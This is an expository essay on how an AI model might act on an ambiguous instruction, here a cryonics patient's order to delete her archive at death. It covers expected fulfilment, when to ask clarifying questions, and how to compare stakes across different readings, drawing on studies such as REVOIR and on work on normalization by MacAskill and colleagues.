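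Suppose that Ana's assistant is 80 per cent sure that she meant something definite, and that reading A has a 0.6 chance of being correct if she did. On the sharpenings that favour A when her meaning is indeterminate, A's total weight is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.68. On the others, it is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Encrypting has the highest expected fulfilment at both weights, so it is now the only option permitted under Caprice. This holds as long as the assistant is more than about 68 per cent sure that she meant something definite.

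Williams also thinks that good agents avoid arbitrary choices when they can. If you have promised the bower bird something blue and can bring either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork, you should bring the spoon, because only the spoon is sure to keep the promise, even though bringing the fork is not definitely wrong. An assistant could apply the same principle to Ana's archive by looking for an action that is acceptable on every reading. Encrypting doesn't qualify if only the best action on each reading is acceptable. But if 7 out of 10 is good enough, encrypting is acceptable on both readings, so the assistant needn't choose between them. This looser standard may be better for carrying out a wish, since people who leave instructions rarely expect perfection.

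## The case for asking, or for answering several readings at once

An assistant can often avoid both an arbitrary choice and a compromise by asking. When Ana first told her assistant to delete her archive at her death, it could have replied, "Does that apply if you are in cryonic storage?" It could also have drafted two versions of the instruction and let her pick one. Supporters of this fifth position think an assistant shouldn't hedge between readings without telling the person when she could say which one she meant.

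With the original scores, the assistant's best option without asking Ana is to encrypt the archive, which has an expected fulfilment of 7.4. If it knew which reading was correct, it could score 10 on either. Her answer is therefore worth 2.6 points, and the assistant should ask if the trouble to her is less than that. If the trouble is less than 3 points on reading A's scale and less than 2 on reading B's, asking is better than encrypting whichever reading is correct, and the assistant doesn't need to compare the two scales.

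### Guess, list or ask

Berant and colleagues let their assistant respond to an ambiguous question in three ways. It can guess one interpretation and answer that, give answers to several interpretations, or ask the user which one they meant. Its reward for a conversation is:

Reward = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the final answer)

Accuracy measures how closely the user's final answer matches the wording of the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The penalty is α for each question and β for each word, and both depend on the situation. A driver listening to a spoken reply might find a long list worse than a question, while someone reading at a desk might prefer the list.

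Suppose asking would raise expected accuracy by δ points. Asking is then better than guessing if α is less than δ. If a list would raise accuracy by δ but add m words, listing is better than guessing if β × m is less than δ. When asking and listing would raise accuracy equally, the assistant should ask if α is less than β × m and list otherwise.

Take the question about Louisville's basketball championships, and suppose the user probably means the men's team. Suppose also that the assistant knows both answers, and that giving both takes ten extra words. Leaving out the words that every reply would contain, the expected rewards are:

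| Probability of the men's team | α | β | Guess | List both | Ask | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 60 | 50 | 98 | Ask |
| 0.6 | 20 | 0.7 | 60 | 93 | 80 | List |
| 0.6 | 20 | 5 | 60 | 50 | 80 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 20 | 5 | 90 | 50 | 80 | Guess |

Language models don't make these trade-offs well without training. Berant and colleagues used two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 9B. One played a user who knew the intended interpretation, and the other played the assistant, which could ask at most one clarifying question. The two penalties varied at random between conversations, and the assistant was given them. For each user question and pair of penalties, the researchers found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across all the interpretations, then trained the assistant on the best conversations that used that sequence. They repeated this three times. The assistant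 was in effect trained to maximize expected fulfilment, with asking and listing added to its options.

They tested it on AmbigQA, a set of general knowledge questions, and PACIFIC, which has questions about financial documents that only the assistant can see. The results for the ambiguous questions were:

| Method | AmbigQA reward | AmbigQA accuracy | PACIFIC reward | PACIFIC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
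| Always guess | 1.3 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 52.3 |
| Always ask | −9.6 | 16.3 | 45.5 | 62.7 |
| Always list | −46.5 | 15.7 | −21.4 | 54.6 |
| Untrained, told the costs and to reason about them | −20.1 | 16.4 | 33.0 | 50.0 |
| Trained | 6.6 | 19.9 | 54.3 | 65.7 |

The trained assistant asked a clarifying question for about 40 per cent of the ambiguous AmbigQA questions and 43 per cent of those in PACIFIC. It asked less when the penalty for asking was higher and gave fewer lists when the penalty for words was higher, even at penalty levels not used in training. When the untrained model answered AmbigQA questions without reasoning first, it asked more as the penalty for asking rose.

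The table also shows that a user's answer to a question helps only as much as the assistant can use it. Asking raised the untrained model's accuracy by about 10 points on PACIFIC but only 2 on AmbigQA, probably because such a small model often didn't know the facts even when it knew which interpretation was correct. With a 2-point penalty for asking, a question was therefore barely worthwhile on AmbigQA.

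Listing several answers works for questions of fact because the user can ignore the ones they don't need. It works for actions only if the assistant can prepare several versions without carrying any of them out. The assistant could show Ana two drafts of her instruction, but it couldn't both delete her archive and keep it. The reward is also the same for every wrong answer, whether it is about basketball or about destroying someone's records.

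### Working out what an answer is worth

A method called REVOIR does take the stakes into account. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, describe it as a procedure that a language model can follow without extra training. One of them, Tan Zhi-Xuan, also worked on CLIPS, the assistant that opened the red door leading to two gems. REVOIR works as follows:

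1. A language model proposes several hypotheses about what the user wants, and scores each one from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR rescales the scores so that they sum to 1, which makes them weights.
2. REVOIR drafts an action and scores it against every hypothesis. The weighted average of these scores, minus any cost to the user, is the value of acting now.
3. It drafts some questions. For each one, it simulates the answer that a user would give if each hypothesis were true, updates the weights, drafts a new action and scores that. The average result, minus the cost of reading the question and writing a reply, is the value of asking.
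4. It asks the best question if the value of asking is higher than the value of acting now. Otherwise it acts.

For readings *r*, actions *a* and possible answers *s*, an ideal version of this rule would compare two quantities:

Value of acting now = max over *a* of Σ *w(r)* × *F(a, r)*

Value of asking = Σ *P(s)* × [max over *a* of Σ *w(r | s)* × *F(a, r)*] − cost of asking

Here *P(s)* is the probability of hearing answer *s*, and *w(r | s)* is the weight of a reading after hearing it. Before subtracting the cost, the value of asking is never lower than the value of acting now, because the assistant could ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. The average gain from being able to change its action is usually called the value of information, an idea from the decision theory of the 1960s.

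A question can reduce uncertainty and still be worthless, because no answer to it would change what the assistant does. Suppose Ana's assistant could ask her sister, whose answer was equally likely to move the weight of reading A from 0.6 to 0.5 or to 0.7. On average, the assistant would be slightly less uncertain afterwards. But encrypting is the best action at both weights, so it would encrypt the archive whatever the sister said.

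Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this difference by comparing REVOIR with a version that valued questions by how much they reduced uncertainty. In tests of the small model Llama-3.1-8B on CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR reached its best correctness score, 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions. The other version asked up to nine and stayed below 0.54. A simpler method, which took a majority vote among twenty lines of reasoning, reached 0.56 with about as many questions as REVOIR but needed more computation.

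The second test, ADAPT, used simulated cooking tasks such as preparing an omelette for breakfast. Each simulated user had hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first, and the score was the percentage of these that the assistant satisfied. REVOIR scored 59 per cent with users whose preferences it had seen as examples and 56 per cent with new users. An assistant that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task scored 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about 6 percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked.

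Some of this advantage came from the examples. Without them, REVOIR satisfied 50 to 52 per cent of the preferences, about the same as always asking, but with one eleventh of the questions. It was also at a disadvantage because it had to ask everything before it started cooking, while the other assistants could ask as they went along. Even after asking its questions, REVOIR missed more than 40 per cent of the preferences.

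More reasoning did not make ordinary models better at deciding when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort and found that it asked very little at any level above "low", while its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. They found similar trends in other reasoning models. The models seemed to use the extra reasoning to write a better answer to the question as they had understood it. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and the strongest current ones may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that an assistant that thinks for longer will ask when it should.

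REVOIR can also rely on the user to correct it. If a wrong first attempt does little harm and the user will say what is wrong with it, acting can reveal as much as asking. When simulated users could correct answers, REVOIR with Llama-3.1-8B needed only two to four questions and corrections in total, and was slightly more accurate than when they could not. It was the only method that needed less clarification when corrections were allowed. The same reasoning would favour encrypting Ana's archive over deleting it, because a revived Ana could undo the encryption.

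Language models played the users in all these tests. Human judges agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. That level of agreement is reasonable, but it doesn't show how real people would react to the questions. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only because of the follow-up it makes possible.

Another weakness is that REVOIR weighs only the hypotheses it has generated. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) adds a "none of the above" option for robots. The robot predicts the results of several possible movements, and a language model judges which results fit the instruction. The method uses test cases with known answers to set a cut-off, so that the options it keeps include a correct one with a chosen probability. If one movement remains, the robot makes it. If several remain, it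 asks the person what they meant, and if only "none of the above" remains, it asks for a demonstration. Unlike REVOIR, this rule doesn't account for the stakes, so the robot would ask about two plausible movements even if the person hardly cared which it made.

### When people ask

People seem to weigh both uncertainty and stakes. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people situations such as a bartender being asked by a customer what drinks there are. The bar had either four drinks or eight, and the customer either almost certainly wanted one type, such as soft drinks, or was equally likely to want either of two. With eight drinks, people were more likely to ask what the customer wanted when they were unsure. With four, uncertainty made them more likely to list everything, but no more likely to ask.

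In a second experiment, 120 people considered situations such as a friend asking for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. In other situations, a mistake meant breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. People rated how likely they were to take various actions on a scale from 0 to 100. A little uncertainty raised the rating for asking a clarifying question by about 20 points, but more uncertainty didn't raise it further. Making the possible mistake more serious raised it by only about 4 points.

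Tsvilodub and colleagues use expected regret to explain the first experiment. For each possible goal, regret is how much worse the chosen action does than the best action for that goal. Expected regret is the average of these regrets, weighted by the probability of each goal. In their model, people are more likely to ask when expected regret is higher. The model was better at predicting how often people asked than versions that ignored either uncertainty or cost, though it did less well at predicting which answer people gave when they didn't ask.

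Expected regret is also the value of a perfectly informative answer. If Ana's assistant encrypts the archive, its regret is 3 on reading A and 2 on reading B, so its expected regret is 2.6 points, as before. The assistant is even less sure what she meant about the holiday photographs, where the weights are 0.51 and 0.49. But leaving them alone loses only 1 point if reading A is correct and nothing if reading B is, so the expected regret is 0.51. If asking a question loses 1 point, the assistant should ask about the archive but not about the photographs.

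Deciding whether to ask still requires comparing the drawbacks of asking with the harm of a mistake on the same scale. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that an overly long answer wastes time, while breaking down the wrong door may be irreversible, and that these harms have no obvious common unit. Asking can also make someone look incompetent, a drawback the researchers didn't study.

### People with unusual wishes

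An assistant that asks only when asking is worthwhile on average can neglect people whose wishes are rare. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan model an assistant that must match a user's yes-or-no preferences on several points. Each user belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, though any given preference may differ from the group's. Each question counts against the assistant as much as one wrong guess.

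Suppose users fall into two groups with opposite tastes, nine in ten belong to the larger group, and nobody departs from their group's tastes. If the assistant serves everyone as a member of the larger group without asking, it gets every preference wrong for one user in ten. With five preferences to match, that is an average of 0.5 wrong guesses per user, which is less than the penalty for asking a question. The assistant should therefore never ask, and the smaller group always gets the opposite of what it wants. With 30 preferences, the average would be 3 wrong guesses, so it would be worth asking one question to identify the user's group. But if individual tastes vary too much, the assistant can infer little about the other preferences from one answer, and asking isn't worthwhile.

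Very few people have arranged for cryonic storage, so a company following such a policy might never have its assistants ask what "die" means. Ana would then get the reading that suits everyone else. An assistant that knew about her cryonics contract could avoid this by asking only customers who had one.

Park and colleagues also consider an assistant that gives extra weight to the users it serves worst. It may hedge by mixing choices that suit each group instead of always serving the likelier one. It may also ask more questions, though in their theoretical model the best number of questions rises and then falls as the weight on the worst-off users grows. If the assistant asked about everything, the burden of answering would cancel the benefit, leaving every user with no net gain.

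They then used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as liked and each question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. Asking four questions gave the highest average welfare. As the worst-off were given more weight, the best number rose to nine and then ten. It didn't fall again, because each question did little enough harm that even the full set left everyone better off than with nothing.

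### What developers tell their assistants to do

The published rules of the main AI developers support asking, but don't quantify its drawbacks. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where instructions don't address a situation. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the assistant should account for all the possibilities if possible when a request is ambiguous, and seek clarification as needed or offer safer alternatives. The summary adds that the assistant should check with the user when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection.

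In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the new text also warns against an assistant that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The assistant may predict what a user would decide after more thought and raise the considerations that might change their mind, but it shouldn't treat the prediction as a decision the user has already made. This is a reason to ask even if the assistant could predict Ana's answer perfectly, because asking leaves the decision with her.

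Claude's constitution has Claude look first for the most plausible interpretation. This is closer to the best-reading rule with questions added than to hedging or listing, which try to cover several readings at once. In the constitution, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, partly because rules may fail to anticipate a situation. Anthropic also wants Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, which is a reason to let them choose between readings.

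These documents describe how the developers want their assistants to behave, which may differ from what the assistants do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### When asking cannot settle it

Asking works only if someone can answer. Ana could have answered when she gave the instruction, but the assistant would have had to think of cryonics first. If it had given the question a 1 per cent chance of ever mattering, her answer would have been worth only 0.026 points. There might have been hundreds of equally unlikely cases, and few people would answer questions about all of them just to delete some files. The time to ask was when she signed the cryonics contract, because the case then became much more likely, and an assistant that didn't ask then can't go back and do so.

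The assistant could instead simulate Ana's reply, as REVOIR does when deciding whether to ask. But the simulated replies would come from the assistant's own weights. They would be "delete" 60 per cent of the time and "keep" 40 per cent, and the assistant would know no more than before. If it acted on one of these replies as though Ana had given it, it would be treating a prediction as her decision.

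Even a person who can answer may not have formed a view yet. In REVOIR and in the model that Berant and colleagues trained, the user has a fixed intention from the start and the reply is evidence of it. If Ana had never thought about cryonics and her meaning was indeterminate, the question would have made her form a view, which might have depended on the wording. "Should I destroy your records while there is still a chance of reviving you?" invites a different answer from "Should I keep your private files after a doctor has declared you dead?"

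An answer formed in this way is still useful, because Ana has the authority to decide what happens to her archive. Her reply would count as a new instruction even if it revealed nothing about the old one. But the assistant should then describe both possibilities fairly, and perhaps give her time to think, because it is helping her decide as well as finding out what she wants.

When asking is impossible or too burdensome, the assistant still needs one of the other rules. The assistant that Berant and colleagues trained then guesses a single interpretation, which in Ana's case would mean deleting the archive. REVOIR instead weighs its options against every hypothesis, so with the same weights and scores it would encrypt the archive.

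## Whether the stakes of different readings can be compared

An assistant that cannot ask the person what they meant, and falls back on expected fulfilment, has to add scores from different readings. The scores in the original table rest on the assumption that a point on reading A is worth the same as a point on reading B.

The scores can have a definite meaning within one reading. On reading A, encrypting scores 7 if Ana would have been indifferent between encrypting the archive for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of deleting it and a 30 per cent chance of leaving it alone. But as MacAskill and colleagues explain, scores based on such gambles have an arbitrary unit and an arbitrary zero. Doubling every score on reading A, or adding 50 to each, would describe her preferences equally well. We can therefore use the gambles to compare encrypting with deleting and leaving on reading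 A, but not to tell whether more is at stake on A or on B.

As an earlier example showed, only the unit can affect which option has the highest expected fulfilment. If a point on B is worth k points on A, the totals in A's points are:

| Action | Expected fulfilment | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the archive | 6 | k is below about 0.56 |
| Encrypt it | 4.2 + 3.2k | k is between about 0.56 and 5.25 |
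| Leave it as it is | 4k | k is above 5.25 |

The assistant therefore doesn't need an exact exchange rate k, since encrypting is the better choice across a nearly tenfold range. But it does need some reason to think that a right rate exists and falls within that range. This is the question of comparability, or whether a difference in score on one reading can be measured against a difference on another. Bargaining avoids the question because rescaling one reading's scores doesn't change the deal, but supporters of expected fulfilment need a basis for choosing k.

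### Ground that two theories share

Some moral theories overlap, and the overlap may provide a common unit for comparing their stakes. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarian theory that counts only humans with one that also counts animals. The same acts are right under both theories whenever only humans are affected, so it seems natural to assume that saving a human life has the same value under both.

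It is hard to say what counts as an overlap. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli once proposed that if two theories agree on the ratio between two differences in value, they also agree on the size of those differences. MacAskill and colleagues show that this leads to contradictions. Suppose Annie and Betty are both 16, and a drug would give each of them nine more years. According to both utilitarianism and a prioritarian theory that values a life at the square root of its length, treating both is twice as good as treating one. By Sepielli's rule, treating one must therefore be worth the same on both theories. The utilitarian gain is 25 − 16 = 9 points and the prioritarian gain is 5 − 4 = 1, so one prioritarian point equals 9 utilitarian points. But if Annie and Betty are 64, the utilitarian gain is still 9, while the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian point equals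 about 16.5 utilitarian points instead of 9. Sepielli has since withdrawn the proposal.

Christian Tarsney compares theories through the kinds of reason they share. If one theory values pleasure and beauty and another values beauty and knowledge, he thinks we should assume that beauty matters equally on both unless we believe something that explains why it wouldn't. MacAskill and colleagues object that this takes for granted the comparisons it was supposed to explain, since a sceptic sees no reason to start from that assumption.

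### A scale that exists independently of any theory

MacAskill and colleagues defend a universal scale, starting from an analogy with mass. We can imagine a world in which every object has twice its actual mass but the ratios between objects stay the same. They think two moral theories can differ in the same way, with identical ratios but more at stake on one of them.

In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Ursula used to think that doing harm was ten times as wrong as allowing it, and now thinks that they are equally wrong. She may have decided that allowing harm is worse than she thought, and might then be horrified by all the deaths she has failed to prevent. Or she may have decided that doing harm is less bad than she thought, and might then blame killers less. These are different changes of mind, even though both leave her with the same ratio between the two wrongs. MacAskill and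 colleagues conclude that each option has an absolute amount of choiceworthiness, just as an object has a mass, and that we can compare these amounts across theories.

Even someone who accepts these abstract quantities has no way to measure them. MacAskill and colleagues concede that, on their account, finding an exchange rate becomes a matter of deciding how to divide one's confidence among endless versions of each theory, which differ in how much is at stake. They would decide this with the usual methods of ethics, such as intuitions about cases.

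Ana's assistant could likewise assign probabilities to several values of k, but the result may depend on which reading's unit it holds fixed. Suppose k is equally likely to be 0.2 or 20. Measured in A's points, a point on B is worth 10.1 on average, and leaving the archive alone scores higher. Measured in B's points, a point on A is worth either 5 or 0.05, which averages about 2.5, and deleting scores higher. If there were a universal scale, the assistant should hold that scale's unit fixed. But if it can't locate the scale, it has no reason to prefer either calculation.

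### Rescaling the scores by a fixed rule

Normalization means rescaling each reading's scores by a fixed rule so that scores from different readings can be added. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) describes rules that make a statistical property of the scores equal across theories, such as the range from worst to best, the distance from the mean to the best or worst, or the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean.

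With the four options in the original table, equalizing the range makes k exactly 1, and the other three rules give values between 0.95 and 1.06. Encrypting ranks first under all four rules. This is unsurprising, because the table already ran from 0 to 10 on both readings.

Normalization gives odd results if it is taken as a claim about how much is really at stake. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with the two utilitarian theories. Suppose that 100 humans are worth 100 points on both, and that adding 800 animals raises the total to 500 on the theory that counts them. Equalizing the ranges shrinks that theory's scores to a fifth, so the 100 humans are worth only 20 points on it. Someone who came to believe that animals matter would also have to believe that humans matter less than before. MacAskill and colleagues therefore reserve normalization for theories that have no true exchange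 rate, where they argue that the fair course is to give equally probable theories "equal say".

Equal say has a drawback when there are only two options, which is that the more probable reading always wins. This happens because all four rules make the gap between the options the same size on both readings. In the case of the holiday photographs, the assistant would stretch the one-point gap on reading A to match the ten-point gap on reading B. It would then delete the photographs if reading A had a weight of 0.51, as it would under the best-reading rule.

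Equalizing the range, which Ted Lockhart proposed, also favours theories that sort actions into two extremes. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 99 per cent confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony, and 1 per cent confidence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. If the ranges are equal, lying is as bad on the second theory as causing that agony is on the first. It would then be wrong for her to lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her confidence in the second theory fell to 0.000001 per cent.

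Variance handles this case better. A theory that puts nearly every action at one extreme or the other has a large variance for its range, so equalizing the variance shrinks its range. A geometrical argument also supports the rule. A theory that scored every option the same would have no influence on any decision. If we plot each theory as a point, using its scores as coordinates, its distance from the nearest theory of that kind is proportional to the square root of its variance. Theories with equal variance are therefore equally far from having no influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider a second definition of equal say, and tentatively favour variance because it is the only rule that follows from reasonable versions of both.

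Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with the same three philosophers, was less convinced. In his post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he compares five rules and finds that range, which he calls the dumbest, has the best formal properties. Adding a duplicate of an existing option changes the variance but not the range. MacAskill and colleagues answer this objection by giving every option a size, so that splitting an option also splits its size and the variance stays the same.

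Armstrong's other test is harder to pass in this way. Suppose an agent will learn some irrelevant detail before acting, such as whether the light from a distant star is slightly redder than expected. It can then plan separately for each colour. Across all its possible plans, the separate choices partly cancel out, which lowers the variance. A theory's weight can therefore depend on a detail that is irrelevant under every theory. Armstrong is most drawn to the distance between the mean and the best, because it measures what an agent can achieve compared with acting at random, but that rule fails the test with duplicates.

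The rules also need a set of options to compare. If the assistant uses only the options in the present decision, an option that nobody would choose can change the result, as the harmful button did in the trolley experiments. Suppose the assistant could also publish the archive, which scores −90 on reading A and 5 on reading B. The range on A is now 100 instead of 10, so equalizing the ranges multiplies B's scores by 10 relative to A's, and the assistant leaves the archive alone instead of encrypting it. Equalizing the variances has the same effect. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that any rule that uses only the present options can rank X above Y in one decision, Y above Z in another and Z above X in a third.

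They prefer to set the scale once, using the average range or variance over all the decisions the agent might face. But then unrelated decisions affect each other. If Ana's assistant is equally likely to face the archive or the photographs, the average range is 5.5 on reading A and 10 on reading B, so k is 0.55. The assistant now keeps the photographs, as it should. But 0.55 is just below the point at which encrypting beats deleting, so it deletes the archive because little is at stake on reading A in the decision about holiday photographs. In the book they wrote with Krister Bykvist, MacAskill and Ord tentatively favour rescaling within each decision, partly because nobody could survey every conceivable option.

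When a theory only ranks the options, MacAskill and colleagues suggest the Borda rule, a voting method. An option's score on a theory is the number of options below it minus the number above it, and the agent weights these scores by its confidence in each theory. For Ana's archive, encrypting wins with 1, ahead of deleting all of it (0.6), leaving it alone (−0.6) and deleting a random half (−1). If deleting a random half is not among the options, deleting all of it wins with 0.4, and encrypting gets 0. Whether the assistant deletes the archive would thus depend on whether it had thought of an option that is worse than encrypting on both readings.

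### What Ana's own trade-offs can settle

The stakes of different readings of a wish should be easier to compare than those of different moral theories, because the readings concern one person who makes trade-offs all the time. People already make such comparisons within a single life. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Laura, who used to think that stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now finds it outrageous. Everyone understands this comparison between the strength of her feelings under two moral views.

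For small and ordinary things, the scale could be what Ana would have paid. Suppose she would have paid £200 to have the archive deleted rather than left alone if she meant reading A, and £600 to have it kept rather than deleted if she meant reading B. Each gap is ten points, so k is 3 and the assistant should encrypt. Hours of her time or effort would work equally well. Tarsney's assumption is also much safer here than between moral theories, because the value Ana put on £100 depended on her finances and tastes, not on what she meant by "die".

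A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly proposed giving a dollar the same value on every theory. The discussion turned up two problems. Money hardly matters on some moral theories, so a dollar is a poor measure of what does. And if the agent divides a budget between theories, a theory that receives less money gains more from each extra dollar. To keep the value of a dollar equal, the agent must then give that theory less weight, so it receives even less money, and eventually none. The commenter concluded that the method was unsuitable for moral uncertainty but still sensible for learning what a person values, which is closer to the assistant's task.

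A third reading can sometimes make two others comparable. In another example from MacAskill and colleagues, Abel doesn't know whether pleasure, achievement or both have value, but he is sure what the exchange rate between them would be if both did. He can reasonably use that rate even when he compares the view that only pleasure matters with the view that only achievement does. Beth has the same doubts, but she is sure that if both had value, they couldn't be measured against each other. She can just as reasonably think that the two views have no exchange rate.

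Ana may have been like Abel or like Beth. If she once paid extra for a storage service that was more private but more likely to lose files, the assistant has some evidence of how much risk of losing files she would accept for more privacy. If she always refused to consider such a choice, the assistant has no evidence of this.

Her trade-offs are least helpful where the readings differ on whether she still exists. Money can benefit a patient who may wake up and need it, but not a dead woman. If the scores measured how well Ana fares from now on, reading A would lack the shared unit. In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) adopts the view that a person who is alive at a given time is neither better nor worse off at that time than someone who isn't. On that view, even the zero point of such a scale is meaningless for someone who no longer exists.

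The assistant can avoid part of this problem by asking what Ana would have paid on the day she gave the instruction. She was alive then on both readings, and people care about what happens after their deaths. But what she would have paid on reading B depends on how likely she thought revival was. Suppose keeping her records would have been worth £10,000 to her if she was certain to be revived. If she gave revival a 1 per cent chance, she might have paid £100, compared with £200 for her privacy on reading A. Then k would be 0.5, and the assistant should delete the records. At 10 per cent, k would be 5, and the assistant should encrypt them.

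This works as long as the assistant's only job is to carry out a wish Ana once had. If reading B is correct because she is still alive, she may also have interests now, as any unconscious patient does. Her old spending habits don't show how much those interests should count against the past wishes of someone who has died, because that is a moral question.

### Where each scale has its zero

An assistant might try to avoid the problem of units by choosing the option with the best worst case. With the original scores, that option is encrypting. It stays the same however much we scale up the scores on reading B, because deleting and leaving each score 0 on one of the readings.

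But as an earlier calculation showed, this rule depends on where each reading's zero is set, and it favours leaving the archive alone if leaving counts as zero on both readings. Any option set at zero on every reading wins unless another option beats it on every reading. For example, if deleting counts as zero, encrypting scores −3 on A and +8 on B, while leaving the archive alone scores −10 on A and +10 on B, so deleting has the best worst case.

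Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem in 2017 while developing inverse reward design, the method behind the robot whose designer forgot about lava. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a set of scores if they would have produced good results, by the standard of her true goal, in the environment where she tested the robot:

P(written scores | true goal) ∝ exp(β × expected true value of the resulting behaviour)

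The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is larger the better the robot thinks she is at designing goals. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each possible goal is, given the scores she wrote. If two sets of scores would have led to the same behaviour in every test, the robot treats them as equally likely, whichever one she wrote. By the same logic, if Ana had only ordinary deaths in mind, her words alone give no reason to prefer reading A to reading B, because both would have led to the same result in every case she considered.

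Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt, grass and target squares. Lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps and none of the training map. In one experiment, the robot's two sensors had always agreed in training, but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. A robot that took the designer's scores literally could end up in the lava, while the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors identified.

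In a harder experiment, the robots had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no label for lava. The cautious robot did about as well as before when the designer based her scores directly on those measurements. Both robots did much worse when a program first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the program sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robot's task was harder because it had to infer the possible goals from behaviour planned on squares the program had already labelled.

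The cautious robot planned for whichever of several plausible goals gave the lowest reward, so it needed a common zero point to compare rewards across goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain in their appendix that "rewards are not absolute, they are relative", and compare three reference points. The first gives the robot's starting position the same value under every goal, which makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure. The second uses the robot's average behaviour in the training environment, and the third compares each route with the alternatives. The second worked best, which they attribute to the training environment's similarity to the test maps. They expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

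For Ana's archive, the starting position would be to leave it alone, so the assistant would do nothing. A rough version of the third method counts the average of the four options as zero on each reading. Encrypting then scores +2 on A and +2.75 on B, which gives it the best worst case. The training environment is harder to apply to Ana's case, because the future she had in mind included both her life, when the assistant was to keep the archive, and her death, when it was to delete it. She didn't indicate which should count as normal for someone whose body is in liquid nitrogen. An assistant that plans for the worst case to avoid justifying an exchange rate between the readings therefore still has to justify its choice of reference point.

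### Options that one reading leaves unranked

So far, each reading has ranked all the options. Suppose we add a reading C with a weight of 0.01, and readings A and B share the remaining 0.99 in the same proportions as before. On reading C, Ana wanted to protect both her privacy and her records but had no set rate for trading one against the other. This reading does not rank deleting, encrypting and leaving the archive against one another. It does rank encrypting above deleting a random half, which is worse for both her privacy and her records.

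Expected fulfilment can't be calculated without a score from every reading, and C doesn't supply one. MacAskill calls this problem infectious incomparability. Even slight confidence in a theory that doesn't rank two options against each other can leave their overall ranking undefined. He finds this "pretty terrifying", because most important decisions involve values that some theory treats as incomparable.

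A natural repair is to fill the gaps in C with scores, in every way that fits the rankings C does contain, and to call one option better overall only if it comes out ahead under every set of scores. MacAskill and colleagues think this works when a theory leaves only some pairs unranked, such as the careers of an excellent clarinettist and an excellent philosopher. It fails when the gaps are wide. On readings A and B together, encrypting leads deleting by 0.99 × 1.4, or about 1.39 points. If the scores for C can put deleting 139 points ahead, a weight of 0.01 is enough to erase that lead. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a view with a credence of 0.01 per cent prevents any ranking between saving a hundred lives and curing one stranger's headache.

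The assistant could instead ignore C whenever it leaves a pair unranked. Jacob Ross used a similar principle to argue that people can disregard nihilism, the view that nothing is better or worse than anything else. MacAskill replies that this principle can produce circular preferences. Suppose one reading ranks deleting above encrypting, a second ranks encrypting above leaving, a third ranks leaving above deleting, and none ranks any other pair. If the assistant ignores the readings that leave a pair unranked, it should prefer deleting to encrypting, encrypting to leaving, and leaving to deleting.

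MacAskill and colleagues would keep the filled-in scores but normalize them, so that they can't be arbitrarily large. They normalize by variance, but normalizing by range is easier to illustrate. If scores on C span no more than 10 points, C can add at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 to the case for deleting, and encrypting stays ahead. Reading C would need a weight of about 0.12 before it could put the ranking in doubt. Tarsney objects that normalization treats the theories as having nothing in common even when they plainly overlap. Privacy, for instance, could matter to Ana as much on C as it does on A, and giving C a separate scale discards that information.

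In his thesis, MacAskill had proposed changing the order of the steps, so that the assistant first works out what each reading permits and then combines the readings. C permits deleting, encrypting or leaving the archive, so it has no effect on the choice between them, whatever its weight. This method is simple, but it treats unranked options as equally good. MacAskill also suspects that it is open only to people who think it can be rational to choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X on separate occasions.

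An assistant may also fail to notice that a person has no ranking. Developers commonly train language models by showing people two answers and asking them to pick the better one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that this leaves people no way to say that the answers are incomparable. Someone who must choose anyway may choose at random, and choose differently the next time. They prove that such a person will look irrational to an assistant that assumes she can always rank her options.

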